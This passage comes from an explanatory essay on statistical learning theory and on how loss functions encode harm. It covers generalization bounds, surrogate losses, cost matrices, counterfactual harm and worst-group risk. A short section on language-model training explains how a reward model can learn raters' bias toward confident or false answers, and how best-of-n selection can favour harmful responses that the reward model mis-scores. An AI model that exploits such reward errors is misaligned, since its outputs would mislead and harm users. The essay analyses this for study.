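For 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is √(ln 40,000 ÷ 20,000), or about 0.023. A model with an empirical risk of 0.05 therefore has a true risk between 0.027 and 0.073. The number of models matters little because it enters through a logarithm. The bound is 0.014 for a single model and 0.030 for a million. The number of examples matters more, since quadrupling it halves the bound.

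The bound also covers ĥ, the model that ERM selects, so its true risk is at most 0.023 above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the model with the lowest true risk in the class. That model's empirical risk is at most 0.023 above its true risk, so the true risk of ĥ is within 0.046 of the lowest in the class.

A gap of 0.023 is far too large for assessing rare failures. If a model has an empirical risk of zero on the 10,000 examples, the bound still allows a failure rate of one in a million or one in a hundred. Reducing the gap to one in a million would take about 5 trillion examples. If the selected model makes no errors, the 1963 argument needs only about 10 million examples to establish a failure rate of at most one in a million for a class of 1,000 models. With 10,000 examples, it establishes a rate of at most about one in a thousand. Engineers who need to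 estimate rarer failures have to use other methods.

### Approximation error and estimation error

A bound on the gap does not tell a developer whether the class contains a good model. The excess risk of a trained model is the difference between its risk and R*, the lowest risk that any predictor could achieve from the same inputs. If h* is the best model in the class, the excess risk has two parts:

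R(ĥ) − R* = [R(ĥ) − R(h*)] + [R(h*) − R*]

The first bracket is the estimation error, which arises because the developer must use a finite sample to find the best model. The second is the approximation error, which arises because the class may not contain the best predictor. Kakade's "regret" compares a model with the best in its class, so it equals the estimation error.

Suppose the delivery firm now records each parcel's weight and destination. The best possible predictor from this information is wrong for 10% of parcels, the best linear rule for 14%, and the linear rule that the firm actually trains for 16%. The excess risk is 0.06, of which 0.04 is approximation error and 0.02 is estimation error. Training on more parcels would reduce only the estimation error. A richer class of models could reduce the approximation error, but would probably increase the estimation error. Reducing the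 remaining 10% would require better information about each parcel.

Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis with separating these two questions from a third, whether the algorithm can find the minimum of the empirical risk. Earlier arguments that a particular machine would learn had not distinguished the three.

### Infinite classes

In the summer of 1966, Chervonenkis found a way to extend the result to infinite classes. The method is to draw 2n examples and split them at random into a training half and a test half. Models that label all 2n examples the same way make the same errors on each half, so the relevant size of the class is the number of different ways its models can label those examples, which is finite even if the class is infinite.

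The growth function m(r) is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on r examples. If the models classify a number by whether it lies below some threshold, there are infinitely many thresholds but only r + 1 labellings of r points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proved that a growth function either equals 2ʳ for every r, so that the class can produce every possible labelling, or grows no faster than a power of r. They stated their main bound for a class of events. If the event for each model is that it makes an error, the event's probability is the model's true risk under the zero-one loss and its frequency is the empirical risk. For n of at least 2/ε²,

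P(largest gap in the class > ε) ≤ 4 m(2n) exp(−ε²n/8)

If the growth function is no larger than a power of r, the exponential term eventually dominates and the probability goes to zero whatever the distribution. For threshold rules with 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 0.107 with probability at least 95%. This bound is looser than the 0.023 for 1,000 models, but it covers an infinite class.

Researchers now summarise the growth function by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear rules on n-dimensional inputs, it is n + 1. Vapnik's bound on the gap depends on the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.63 for a class with a VC dimension of 1,000. For a class with a VC dimension of 10,000, the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee even for a model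 with no training errors, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

When data are scarce relative to the VC dimension, Vapnik recommends structural risk minimization. The developer arranges the models in nested classes of increasing VC dimension, minimizes the empirical risk in each, and picks the class with the smallest sum of empirical risk and bound. One way to build such classes is to limit the size of a neural network's weights, which is the reasoning behind weight decay. On handwritten and printed digits from American mail, a network trained by ERM alone misread 5.1% of 2,007 test examples. Training methods based on structural risk minimization reduced this to 4.1% and 3.95% with the same architecture, and a version that fitted separate predictors to different regions of the input reached 3.3%, compared with about 2.5% for people.

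These improvements are smaller than 0.030, the finite-class bound for a single model on 2,007 examples. The standard error of an error rate near 5% on a test of that size is only about 0.005. The bound is much larger partly because it has to hold for every distribution. It is poorly suited to comparing two good models, but it explains what makes learning possible.

The central theorem in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) is that ERM converges to the lowest risk in the class if and only if the largest amount by which any model's empirical risk understates its true risk converges to zero. This condition is called uniform one-sided convergence. Vapnik concludes that any analysis of ERM must be a "worst case analysis", where the worst case is the model in the class with the largest such gap. Each model's risk is still an average over examples.

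### When the assumptions fail

The finite-class bound assumes that the examples are independent, that they come from the distribution on which the model will be used, and that the loss has a known maximum. It also assumes that the class was fixed before anyone saw the data. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a model after looking at its test score is searching a larger class than the set of models in the final comparison.

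Dependence between examples reduces the effective sample size. If 10,000 images of the road come from 100 car journeys, and the images from each journey are nearly identical, the sample is worth little more than 100 independent examples. The bound for 1,000 models is then about 0.23 instead of 0.023. The empirical risk may look equally precise in both cases, because it is calculated the same way wherever the examples came from.

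If the distribution in use differs from the one the training examples came from, the bound still holds for the old distribution but doesn't limit the risk on the new one. More examples from the old distribution don't help. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that even when the distribution is the same, the training set may contain no examples from regions where they are rare, and the model's predictions there depend on the developer's choice of hypothesis class.

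They also observe that a system in use makes a finite number of predictions, so the average loss its users experience is also an empirical risk. A model with a true error rate of 1% that makes 20 predictions has a 1.7% chance of getting at least two wrong, which is an error rate of 10% or more. A large test set does not reduce this variation.

The assumption of a bounded loss matters most when harms are severe. If the largest possible loss is M instead of 1, the bound grows by a factor of M. With a largest loss of 9,001, as for system B in the first section, the bound of 0.023 becomes about 207. Vapnik notes that if the loss has no maximum, no such inequality is possible without further information about the losses or the distribution. For example, an accident with a probability of one in a million and a loss of 100 million adds 100 to the true risk, but a sample of 10,000 examples has a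 99% chance of not containing it.

### Surrogate losses

Developers often train a model on a surrogate loss, which stands in for the loss they care about and is easier to minimize. For example, the zero-one loss is a natural measure of a classifier's errors, but it is hard to minimize. Neural networks learn through many small changes to their weights, each in a direction that reduces the loss. A small change usually changes no classifications, so the zero-one loss stays constant and doesn't indicate which direction to move the weights.

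The usual surrogate for classification is cross-entropy. The model gives each possible answer a probability, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Cross-entropy is a good choice because its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, and a model with the true probabilities makes the fewest errors if it always picks the most probable answer.

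Short of that ideal, the two losses can rank models differently. Suppose model A gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 0.51 in every case. It makes no errors and has a cross-entropy of 0.67. Model B gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 in 95% of cases and 0.4 in the other 5%, so it is wrong 5% of the time, but its cross-entropy is only 0.055. A developer who ranks the models by the surrogate will choose B.

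### The training objectives of language models

A language model begins with the same surrogate. Its first and longest stage of training uses large amounts of text, divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model assigns probabilities to all the tokens that could come next. Its empirical risk is the average of

−ln p(next token | preceding tokens)

over the training text. This is maximum likelihood, and therefore ERM, with text as the data. The guarantees above do not carry over directly. Tokens from the same document are not independent, and the loss has no maximum unless the developer prevents the probabilities from falling too close to zero.

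Even a perfect guarantee would apply only to prediction. Suppose that in the training text, a description of a poisonous mushroom is followed by "poisonous" 80% of the time and by "edible" 20% of the time, because many of the writers were mistaken. A model that reproduces these proportions has an expected cross-entropy of 0.50 on that word, the lowest possible. A model that gives "poisonous" a probability of 0.99 has an expected cross-entropy of 0.93. Fewer people would be poisoned if they relied on the second model, yet its statistical risk is nearly twice as high, because the training loss treats the mistaken sentences like any other data.

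Developers therefore add later stages of training that reward preferred responses. In a common method, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to give the preferred response the higher score. Its loss is

−ln σ(score of preferred response − score of other response)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores one point higher, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. This is another case of ERM, and a low risk means that the reward model predicts the comparisons well. If the people who made them favoured confident answers and could not spot false ones, it will predict that too.

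The developer then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The loss is the negative of the score, plus any penalty. The average is over prompts and the model's own responses, so the distribution of responses changes during training. The reward model may have learned from comparisons of responses quite different from those the language model now produces.

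Chervonenkis's argument about the clinic also applies here. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 randomly drawn responses is harmful but mistakenly gets the highest possible score from the reward model, and that all others score lower. If the developer generates 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a harmful one is 9.5%. With 1,000 responses, it is 63%. Reinforcement learning can favour the same mistakes because it gradually makes high-scoring responses more probable.

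## The loss function and what counts as harm

Training lowers whatever the loss function measures, so the choice of loss function determines which errors matter. In the first section, systems A and B each handled a million requests and had the same risk of 0.01. System A made 10,000 errors, each with a loss of 1. System B made 1,000 errors, one with a loss of 9,001 and the rest with a loss of 1. If every error counts as 1, system B's risk falls to 0.001 and it looks ten times better than system A, although neither system's errors have changed.

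### Cost matrices

When there are only a few possible decisions and a few possible truths, a developer can write down a loss for every combination. The resulting table is a cost matrix. Suppose a hospital uses a model to help decide where patients should go, and its doctors agree on these costs:

| Decision | Illness is mild | Illness is serious | Illness is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
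| Admit to a ward | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| Admit to intensive care | 10 | 5 | 0 |

For one patient, the model gives probabilities of 0.90 for a mild illness, 0.08 for a serious one and 0.02 for a critical one. The expected loss from sending the patient home is 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 21.6, compared with 2.8 for the ward and 9.4 for intensive care, so the patient should go to the ward. The zero-one loss can also be written as a loss matrix, with 0 for the three correct decisions and 1 for the other six. Minimizing it would mean sending the patient home, because that decision has a 90% chance of being correct, compared with 8% for the ward.

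The exact costs change the decision for only some patients. For this patient, the ward is the better choice as long as sending home a critically ill person costs more than 60, so costs of 1,000 and 10,000 lead to the same decision. For a patient with a 0.9% chance of a serious illness and a 0.1% chance of a critical one, home is the better choice if that cost is 1,000, but the ward is better if it is 10,000. Developers can build the costs into a surrogate loss, or train the model to give probabilities and apply the cost matrix afterwards.

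Adding the same amount to every cost in a column does not change any decision, because it raises the expected cost of all three options equally. The hospital could count a failure to help a critically ill patient as a loss of 1,000, or count helping as a gain of 1,000, and get the same recommendations. A cost matrix therefore does not distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them.

### Severity scales

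Safety engineers often replace the matrix with a scale of injuries. Tewari and Paiva (2022), in *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments*, use six levels, from 0 for no injury to 4 for one death and 5 for several deaths. They assign these levels losses of 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The risk of a hazard is its expected loss per day. To calculate it, they multiply the expected number of incidents per day at each level by the loss for that level, then add the results. They use these risks to decide which hazards safety inspectors should observe most often.

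They call the losses "rather arbitrary" but want each level to count for much more than the one below it. The size of that factor can change the ranking of hazards. Suppose each level counts for ten times the one below it, and one hazard causes two injuries a day at level 1 while another causes one death, at level 4, every 1,000 days. Their risks are 2 and 1, so inspectors should pay more attention to the minor injuries. If the factor were 100, the risks would be 2 and 1,000, and the hazard that causes deaths would rank first.

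The scale also reflects a judgement about large accidents. It assigns a loss of 10,000 to any accident that kills several people, whether it kills two or fifty. Two deaths in one accident therefore count five times as much as two deaths in separate accidents, and the other 48 deaths in an accident that kills fifty add nothing to the loss.

Some researchers rank harms by severity instead of scoring them numerically. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue that numerical severity scores for AI incidents are often arbitrary or inconsistent. They cite a finding that curators of one incident database often rate the same incident differently. They rank severity levels and measure how far each type of harm is concentrated at particular levels. They compare their measure with an index based on average ranks, and show that with ranked data each is a linear transformation of the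 other.

Averaging ranks still assumes a severity scale, though, because it treats every step as equal. Ranks alone don't determine how many minor harms are as bad as one severe harm. Suppose one group of 100 incidents has 99 at level 1 and one at level 5, and a second group has all 100 at level 2. The second group has the higher average rank (2 against 1.04), but on Tewari and Paiva's scale the first has the higher average loss (about 101 against 10).

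### Varshney's definition of safety

A severity scale gives a number to every bad outcome, including trivial ones. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) counts an undesired outcome as a harm, rather than an inconvenience, only if its loss exceeds a threshold. He defines risk as the expected loss from harm, and safety as the reduction of both this risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that could in principle be obtained. An analyst who knows the distribution of outcomes can calculate the risk, but one who does not fully know it also faces epistemic uncertainty.

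This definition joins the two meanings of "risk" by keeping the formula for statistical risk but requiring the loss to measure how badly people are affected, for example by a numerical level of illness. Wald set every loss above his cut-off to 1, whereas Varshney leaves losses above his threshold unchanged.

Varshney and Alemzadeh define harm and safety in the same way but call risk "the expected value of the cost", without limiting it to harm. By their definition, systems A and B both have a risk of 0.01. If risk is limited to harm and the threshold is 100, system A's risk is zero, because none of its errors is a harm, and system B's is about 0.009. System B is therefore ten times better than system A under the zero-one loss, equal to it on total severity, and worse when small costs are excluded.

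The threshold lets us identify which applications need special care. Varshney lists medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing as cases where errors can do real harm. He considers ordinary risk minimization sufficient for choosing a news story for a web portal or a compression level for a video stream. Varshney and Alemzadeh don't usually treat poor recommendations as safety hazards, because the harm to people is not immediate and severe.

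Their approach leaves out harms that are small for each person or slow to appear. If an error costs each of a million people €50 and the threshold is €100, the expected cost of harm is zero. Guide 51 sets no minimum severity for harm and limits the risk instead. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that such limits vary widely, with the public accepting hundreds of thousands of deaths a year on the roads but only tens in commercial aircraft.

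They see an advantage in machine learning because its loss function is explicit, so a developer can include harm to people in it. They recognise that this is easier in some fields than others. A loan decision has a handful of outcomes, but a self-driving car or surgical robot has so many that nobody could list them all and ask people to rate the severity of each. They suggest estimating severity from data in such cases.

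In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, quoted in the first section, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) object mildly to defining risk as expected harm. They find this "a bit different" from the definition in the aviation standard ARP4754A, which combines an event's probability with its severity. They suggest keeping the mathematical function but linking it to severity, so that engineers could express requirements such as safety margins.

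Aviation engineers might resist a single average because it can favor a design with more catastrophic failures. Suppose a minor failure has a loss of 1 and a catastrophic one has a loss of a million. An aircraft design with one minor failure per 1,000 hours and one catastrophic failure per billion hours has an expected loss of 0.002 per hour. An alternative with one minor failure per 100,000 hours and 1.5 catastrophic failures per billion hours has an expected loss of about 0.0015 per hour. The alternative has the lower risk on Varshney and Alemzadeh's wording, but it breaks the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Separate limits of the kind Wald discussed would rule it out before anyone compared expected losses.

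### What a single number leaves out

A loss that compares a prediction with the truth is usually zero when the prediction is correct, but a correct prediction can still lead to harm. For example, a language model can give accurate instructions for making a poison. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, therefore separates harm caused by technical failure from harm caused by intended behaviour or misuse.

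The loss also depends on whose harm it measures. In Varshney's loan example, applicants want approval whether or not they can repay, lenders want to approve only those who probably will, and society wants fair treatment of groups defined by race or gender. He says that, of these three views, only the lender's fits the usual choice of loss. If a default costs the lender €10,000 and a good loan earns €1,000, the lender minimizes its expected loss by approving applicants whose probability of default is below 1/11, or about 9%. It would therefore refuse an applicant with a 15% probability of default, who would probably have repaid, and the calculation leaves out the harm to that applicant.

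Adding up everyone's losses does not show how they are distributed. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, compare two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One policy in effect chooses them at random, while the other harms only people from an identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans. For such cases, Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest limiting a protected group's risk of harm to 5/4 of everyone else's. A model with risks of 0.02 for the protected group and 0.01 for the others would exceed this limit, even if its average risk were the lowest available.

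Srivastava prefers a register of consequences with no overall score. It has twelve categories, including physical safety, privacy and dignity, and each entry records who is affected, how severe the harm is, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. The register keeps information that a sum would discard, but anyone choosing between two systems still has to weigh the entries. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions.

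### Counterfactual harm

Expected loss also does not depend on how an outcome came about. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rate under treatment 1 is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as under treatment 2. If a death has a loss of 1 and a recovery a loss of 0, both treatments have a statistical risk of 0.2.

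Richens and colleagues state that doctors nevertheless systematically favour treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it. They base their measure on the counterfactual comparative account, a widely held view in philosophy that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. To measure the harm, they compare her outcome with the one she would have had under a default action, here no treatment. If the default would have been better for her, the harm is the difference in utility, and otherwise it is zero. They measure benefit by the same comparison in the other direction.

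| | Would have died untreated but recovers (benefit) | Would have recovered untreated but dies (harm) | Benefit − harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last column equals the rise in the recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Anyone who maximizes expected utility will therefore accept an extra unit of harm for an extra unit of benefit. To change this, they subtract a penalty from the utility:

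V = U − λ × harm

where λ is the decision-maker's aversion to harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1.

With a large λ, a doctor may choose a treatment even though more patients would die. Suppose a third treatment cures 90% of patients and kills 10%, half of whom would have recovered untreated. It scores 0.9 − 0.05λ. If λ is above 2, a doctor would still choose treatment 1, although twice as many patients would die as with the third. Someone who gives great weight to not killing may accept this, but the patients would probably prefer the third treatment.

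Counterfactual harm is also much harder to measure than statistical risk. A randomized trial that recorded only deaths would find that 50% of untreated patients died, compared with 20% of patients on either treatment. These results are compatible with any harm between 0 and 0.2 for each treatment, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 holds only if the treatment is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered without it and patients who would not. Because both treatments have the same death rate, a researcher needs to know how they work to distinguish the harm they cause.

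Later papers apply the idea to AI systems. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the harm rate, the proportion of people who do worse under one action than under another, from the harm value, which also reflects how much worse they do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that an outside observer can use data on an AI's behaviour to infer approximately the harm that the AI's internal model predicts its decisions will cause.

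### Causes and defaults

A simple comparison with what would have happened otherwise can miss harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake. Rebels were about to attack the camp and would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so the comparison shows no harm, yet it seems clear that the drone harmed them.

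Beckers and colleagues therefore require that the action actually caused the outcome, even if something else would have caused it later. Their test for causation lets an analyst hold other facts fixed. The rebels did not in fact kill the refugees, so the analyst holds that fixed and asks what would have happened without the bomb. The refugees would have survived, so the bomb counts as a cause of their deaths. To be a harm, an action must cause an outcome that is worse than some alternative and whose utility is below a default level.

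Beckers and colleagues measure harm against a default level of utility, whereas Richens and colleagues use a default action. The difference matters when a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor took the default action, so the harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. Their definition counts this as harm if the default level of utility is good health.

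People can disagree about the default, which Beckers and colleagues regard as a strength of their account. If a customer leaves no tip, an American waiter who relies on tips is worse off than expected, while a waiter in a country where few people tip has only missed a benefit. Beckers and colleagues explain disagreements over euthanasia in the same way.

The list of alternatives can be just as contentious. In another of their examples, an autonomous car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, less severely than hitting the other car would have. The manufacturer can say that the car's action harmed Bob but that the only alternative was worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have avoided both collisions. Under the definition, who is right depends on whether an alert was a real option and would have worked.

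Richens and colleagues find that treatment 1 harms no patients and treatment 2 harms 10%, while Beckers and colleagues find that they harm 16% and 20%. Beckers and colleagues consider all three options together instead of comparing each treatment only with no treatment. The 16% matches the proportion of patients who would die under treatment 1 but be cured by treatment 2, if the two treatments' effects are independent (0.2 × 0.8). The 20% is everyone treatment 2 kills, including patients the disease would have killed anyway. Treatment 1 does less harm than treatment 2 on both accounts.

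### Whether preferences about harm are coherent

A further objection is that avoiding counterfactual harm can lead to inconsistent choices. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct a hypothetical example with three options for tuberculosis and six outcomes, ranked from 1 for death to 6 for a full cure without side effects:

| Option | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
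| No treatment | Death (1) for 1/6 of patients, latent infection (4) for 5/6 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Highly resistant infection (2) for 1/2, cure with side effects (5) for 1/2 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Less resistant infection (3) for 5/6, cure without side effects (6) for 1/6 | 3.5 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new option helps at least as many patients as it harms will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment, so the same rule leads the doctor back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which cannot produce such a cycle.

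The circle appears because the doctor changes the baseline at each step and ignores the size of each harm. If the default action stays the same, the penalty proposed by Richens and colleagues keeps one baseline and accounts for the size of each harm. It gives every option a single score, and ranking options by score can't produce a circle.

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) raise a different problem in *Russian roulette*. A player must choose between a revolver that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose his utility is 1 if he chooses the first revolver and survives but would have died with the second, 0.5 if he chooses the second and survives but would have died with the first, and 0 otherwise. If the two results are independent, the first revolver has an expected utility of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the second has 0.5 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42. Maximizing expected utility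 therefore selects the first revolver, even though it is more likely to kill him.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the problem is applying this utility function to this case. They apply the same numbers to a judge who can release an arrested person or demand cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest for 14% of people and cause one for 12%. A judge who gives twice as much weight to an arrest that bail causes as to one it prevents would choose release, and many people would find that reasonable.

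They also prove that such preferences satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty, if an outcome includes what would have happened under the alternatives. The preferences can break the axioms only if an outcome includes only what actually happened. Koch and colleagues point out that counterfactual utility also fits Wald's theory if the state of nature covers everyone's outcomes under every possible decision. The proof answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show which harms deserve extra weight.

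Gelman and Mikhaeil also doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened. In their example, spinning the revolver's cylinder is part of the game, and nothing about the player determines where it stops. They suggest replacing each alternative outcome with a probability of survival. Koch and colleagues object that there is more than one way to do this, and that under mild conditions the replacement removes the special weight on causing harm that motivated the approach.

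### Choosing a loss as a value judgement

All these methods require someone to decide how bad each kind of error is. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid such decisions. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient requires stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers now call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

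Applying the pedestrian detector's threshold rule to the drug makes the argument precise. If wrongly declaring the drug safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, declaring it safe minimizes expected loss only if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.999.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people weigh the consequences of error. A scientist usually can't know what those consequences are, because people use the same hypothesis for different purposes. Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine, which a doctor might give to a child and a vet to a monkey. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct. Jeffrey answered that having a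 degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it.

Heather Douglas moved the argument to earlier stages of research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She discussed experiments on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, in which pathologists examined the same liver slides on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling an unclear slide cancerous raises the chance of a false alarm, and calling it harmless raises the chance of missing a danger. These decisions affect the probability that the scientist eventually reports.

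Both arguments apply to machine learning. Jeffrey's advice resembles training a model to give probabilities and leaving the cost matrix to the hospital, which lets two hospitals with different costs use the same model. Douglas's argument applies to the labels in the training data, because somebody had to decide how to classify the difficult cases. It also applies to the training loss, because no model is accurate everywhere and the loss affects where its probabilities are most accurate.

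In *Values and Inductive Risk in Machine Learning Modelling* (2021), Koray Karaca argues that the data alone do not determine a classifier, and that developers have to make social value judgements when they decide how heavily to weight each kind of error. In *On Predicting Recidivism* (2020), Justin Biddle similarly argues that designing tools to predict reoffending involves trade-offs between values. A developer who uses the zero-one loss by default has also made such a judgement, by treating all errors as equally bad.

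Choosing a loss function is a value judgement, but some choices are better than others. A loss that treats a missed pedestrian and a needless stop as equal is hard to defend, and evidence about injuries can help to correct it. Because the choice depends on values, a technical measure of accuracy cannot settle it, and people harmed by the errors have a claim to influence it.

### Pricing harms

A single loss function requires a common scale for deaths, injuries, lost privacy and money, which some ethicists think is a mistake. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people are right to value different things in different ways. She says a price suits a commodity, which people use, but not a person, whom they respect. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981), Steven Kelman observes that people often demand much more to give something up than they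 would pay to get it. The price of clean air therefore depends on whether residents already have a right to it, just as the size of a harm depends on the default.

Srivastava takes a similar position on AI systems. His method does not convert non-monetary harms into prices or add them to financial losses, and it does not let a business benefit outweigh an absolute prohibition. It allows users to calculate an expected loss only for categories of harm with a suitable numerical scale, such as hours of disruption.

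Decision theorists reply that people who refuse to state a price for preventing a death still act on one. Suppose a hospital pays €1 million for a monitoring system that it expects to prevent half a death, and declines to pay €5 million for another that it expects to prevent a tenth of a death. It has paid €2 million per death prevented and refused to pay €50 million, so its choices are consistent with any price between those figures. If it had bought the expensive system instead of the cheap one, it would have paid €4 million more and could expect to prevent 0.4 fewer deaths. Stating a price helps avoid this kind of mistake.

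If preventing deaths had absolute priority over every other good, a hospital would have to spend its whole budget on ever smaller reductions in the risk of death and could never pay for pain relief. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms exclude absolute priority for any harm, because under them a small enough probability of even the worst outcome can be worth accepting for some gain.

However, the hospital's purchases do not prove that it has a complete scale of values. The axioms also assume that a person can compare any two options, which many ethicists deny. Someone may be unable to say whether losing her sight would be worse than losing her hearing. If she thought the two losses equally bad, adding €100 to one of them should make her prefer it, but it probably would not. She may have to choose anyway, and her choice need not mean that she has a fixed rate of exchange between sight and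 hearing.

This view is compatible with setting a limit on deaths alongside a separate loss for money. The parachute buyer's limit implied a range for how serious one error was relative to the other. Decision theorists can check whether that range fits the buyer's other choices, and the buyer can accept the check without agreeing that any number in the range measures the value of a life.

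## The probability distribution behind the average

People who agree on how bad each harm is can still report very different risks for the same system, because an expected loss depends on what it averages over. One person may average over interactions, and another over users or years. They may also not know, or disagree about, how common each kind of user is.

### Per interaction, per user or per year

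Suppose each interaction with a chatbot has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a particular harm. For a user who has 1,000 interactions, the probability of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in a thousand. Over a billion interactions across all users, the expected number of harms is 1,000, and at least one is practically certain.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, illustrate the ambiguity with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rains on 40% of days like this one, or that each moment of the day has a 40% chance of being wet, in which case it will almost certainly rain at some point. The EU AI Act imposes duties according to an AI system's safety risk. A company could calculate the probability of harm per interaction and call the risk low, while a regulator who considered the probability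 of any harm during a year would call it high.

Companies make some of these assessments themselves, so Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks the interpretation of probability that suits it. A company that treats the observed frequency of a harm as its probability also has a reason to collect little data, because a harm nobody has observed gets a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

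If two systems are used equally, the same one has the lower expected loss whichever unit is chosen, because expected losses add up. With a loss of 1 per harm, the chatbot's risk is 0.000001 per interaction and 0.001 per user. The unit matters when engineers compare a risk with a limit. The chatbot would meet a limit of one in 100,000 per interaction but exceed the same limit per user.

The number of people harmed also depends on whether the harms are independent. Suppose one user in 100,000 is harmed in one interaction in ten, and no one else is ever harmed. The overall rate is still one harm per million interactions. Among a million users with 1,000 interactions each, about ten people would be harmed about 100 times each. If the harms were independent, about 1,000 people would be harmed, nearly all of them only once.

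### Errors concentrated on a minority

Suppose a speech recognizer gets 2% of requests wrong for 95% of its users and 40% wrong for the other 5%, whose accent is rare in the training data. If everyone uses it equally, the average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. A second model has an error rate of 5% for everyone. A developer who minimizes the average will choose the first model, because a one-point reduction in the majority's error rate offsets a 19-point increase in the minority's.

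The choice depends on the mix of users. The first model's average error is 2% plus 38% times the minority's share, so the second model has the lower average error when that share exceeds 7.9%.

Another way to compare the models is by their worst-group risk:

R_worst(h) = largest value of E[L(h(X), Y) | group g] over all groups g

The worst group's risk is 40% for the first model and 5% for the second. It can be computed without knowing the groups' shares. For any mix of users, the overall risk is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so its largest possible value is the worst group's risk. Minimizing the worst group's risk is Wald's minimax criterion, with the mix of users as the unknown state of nature. Training a model by this criterion is called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO.

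### Training for the worst group

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) tested group DRO on three datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer. In Waterbirds, a model classifies pictures of birds, and most waterbirds appear against water. In CelebA, it recognizes blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. Each combination of answer and feature is a group.

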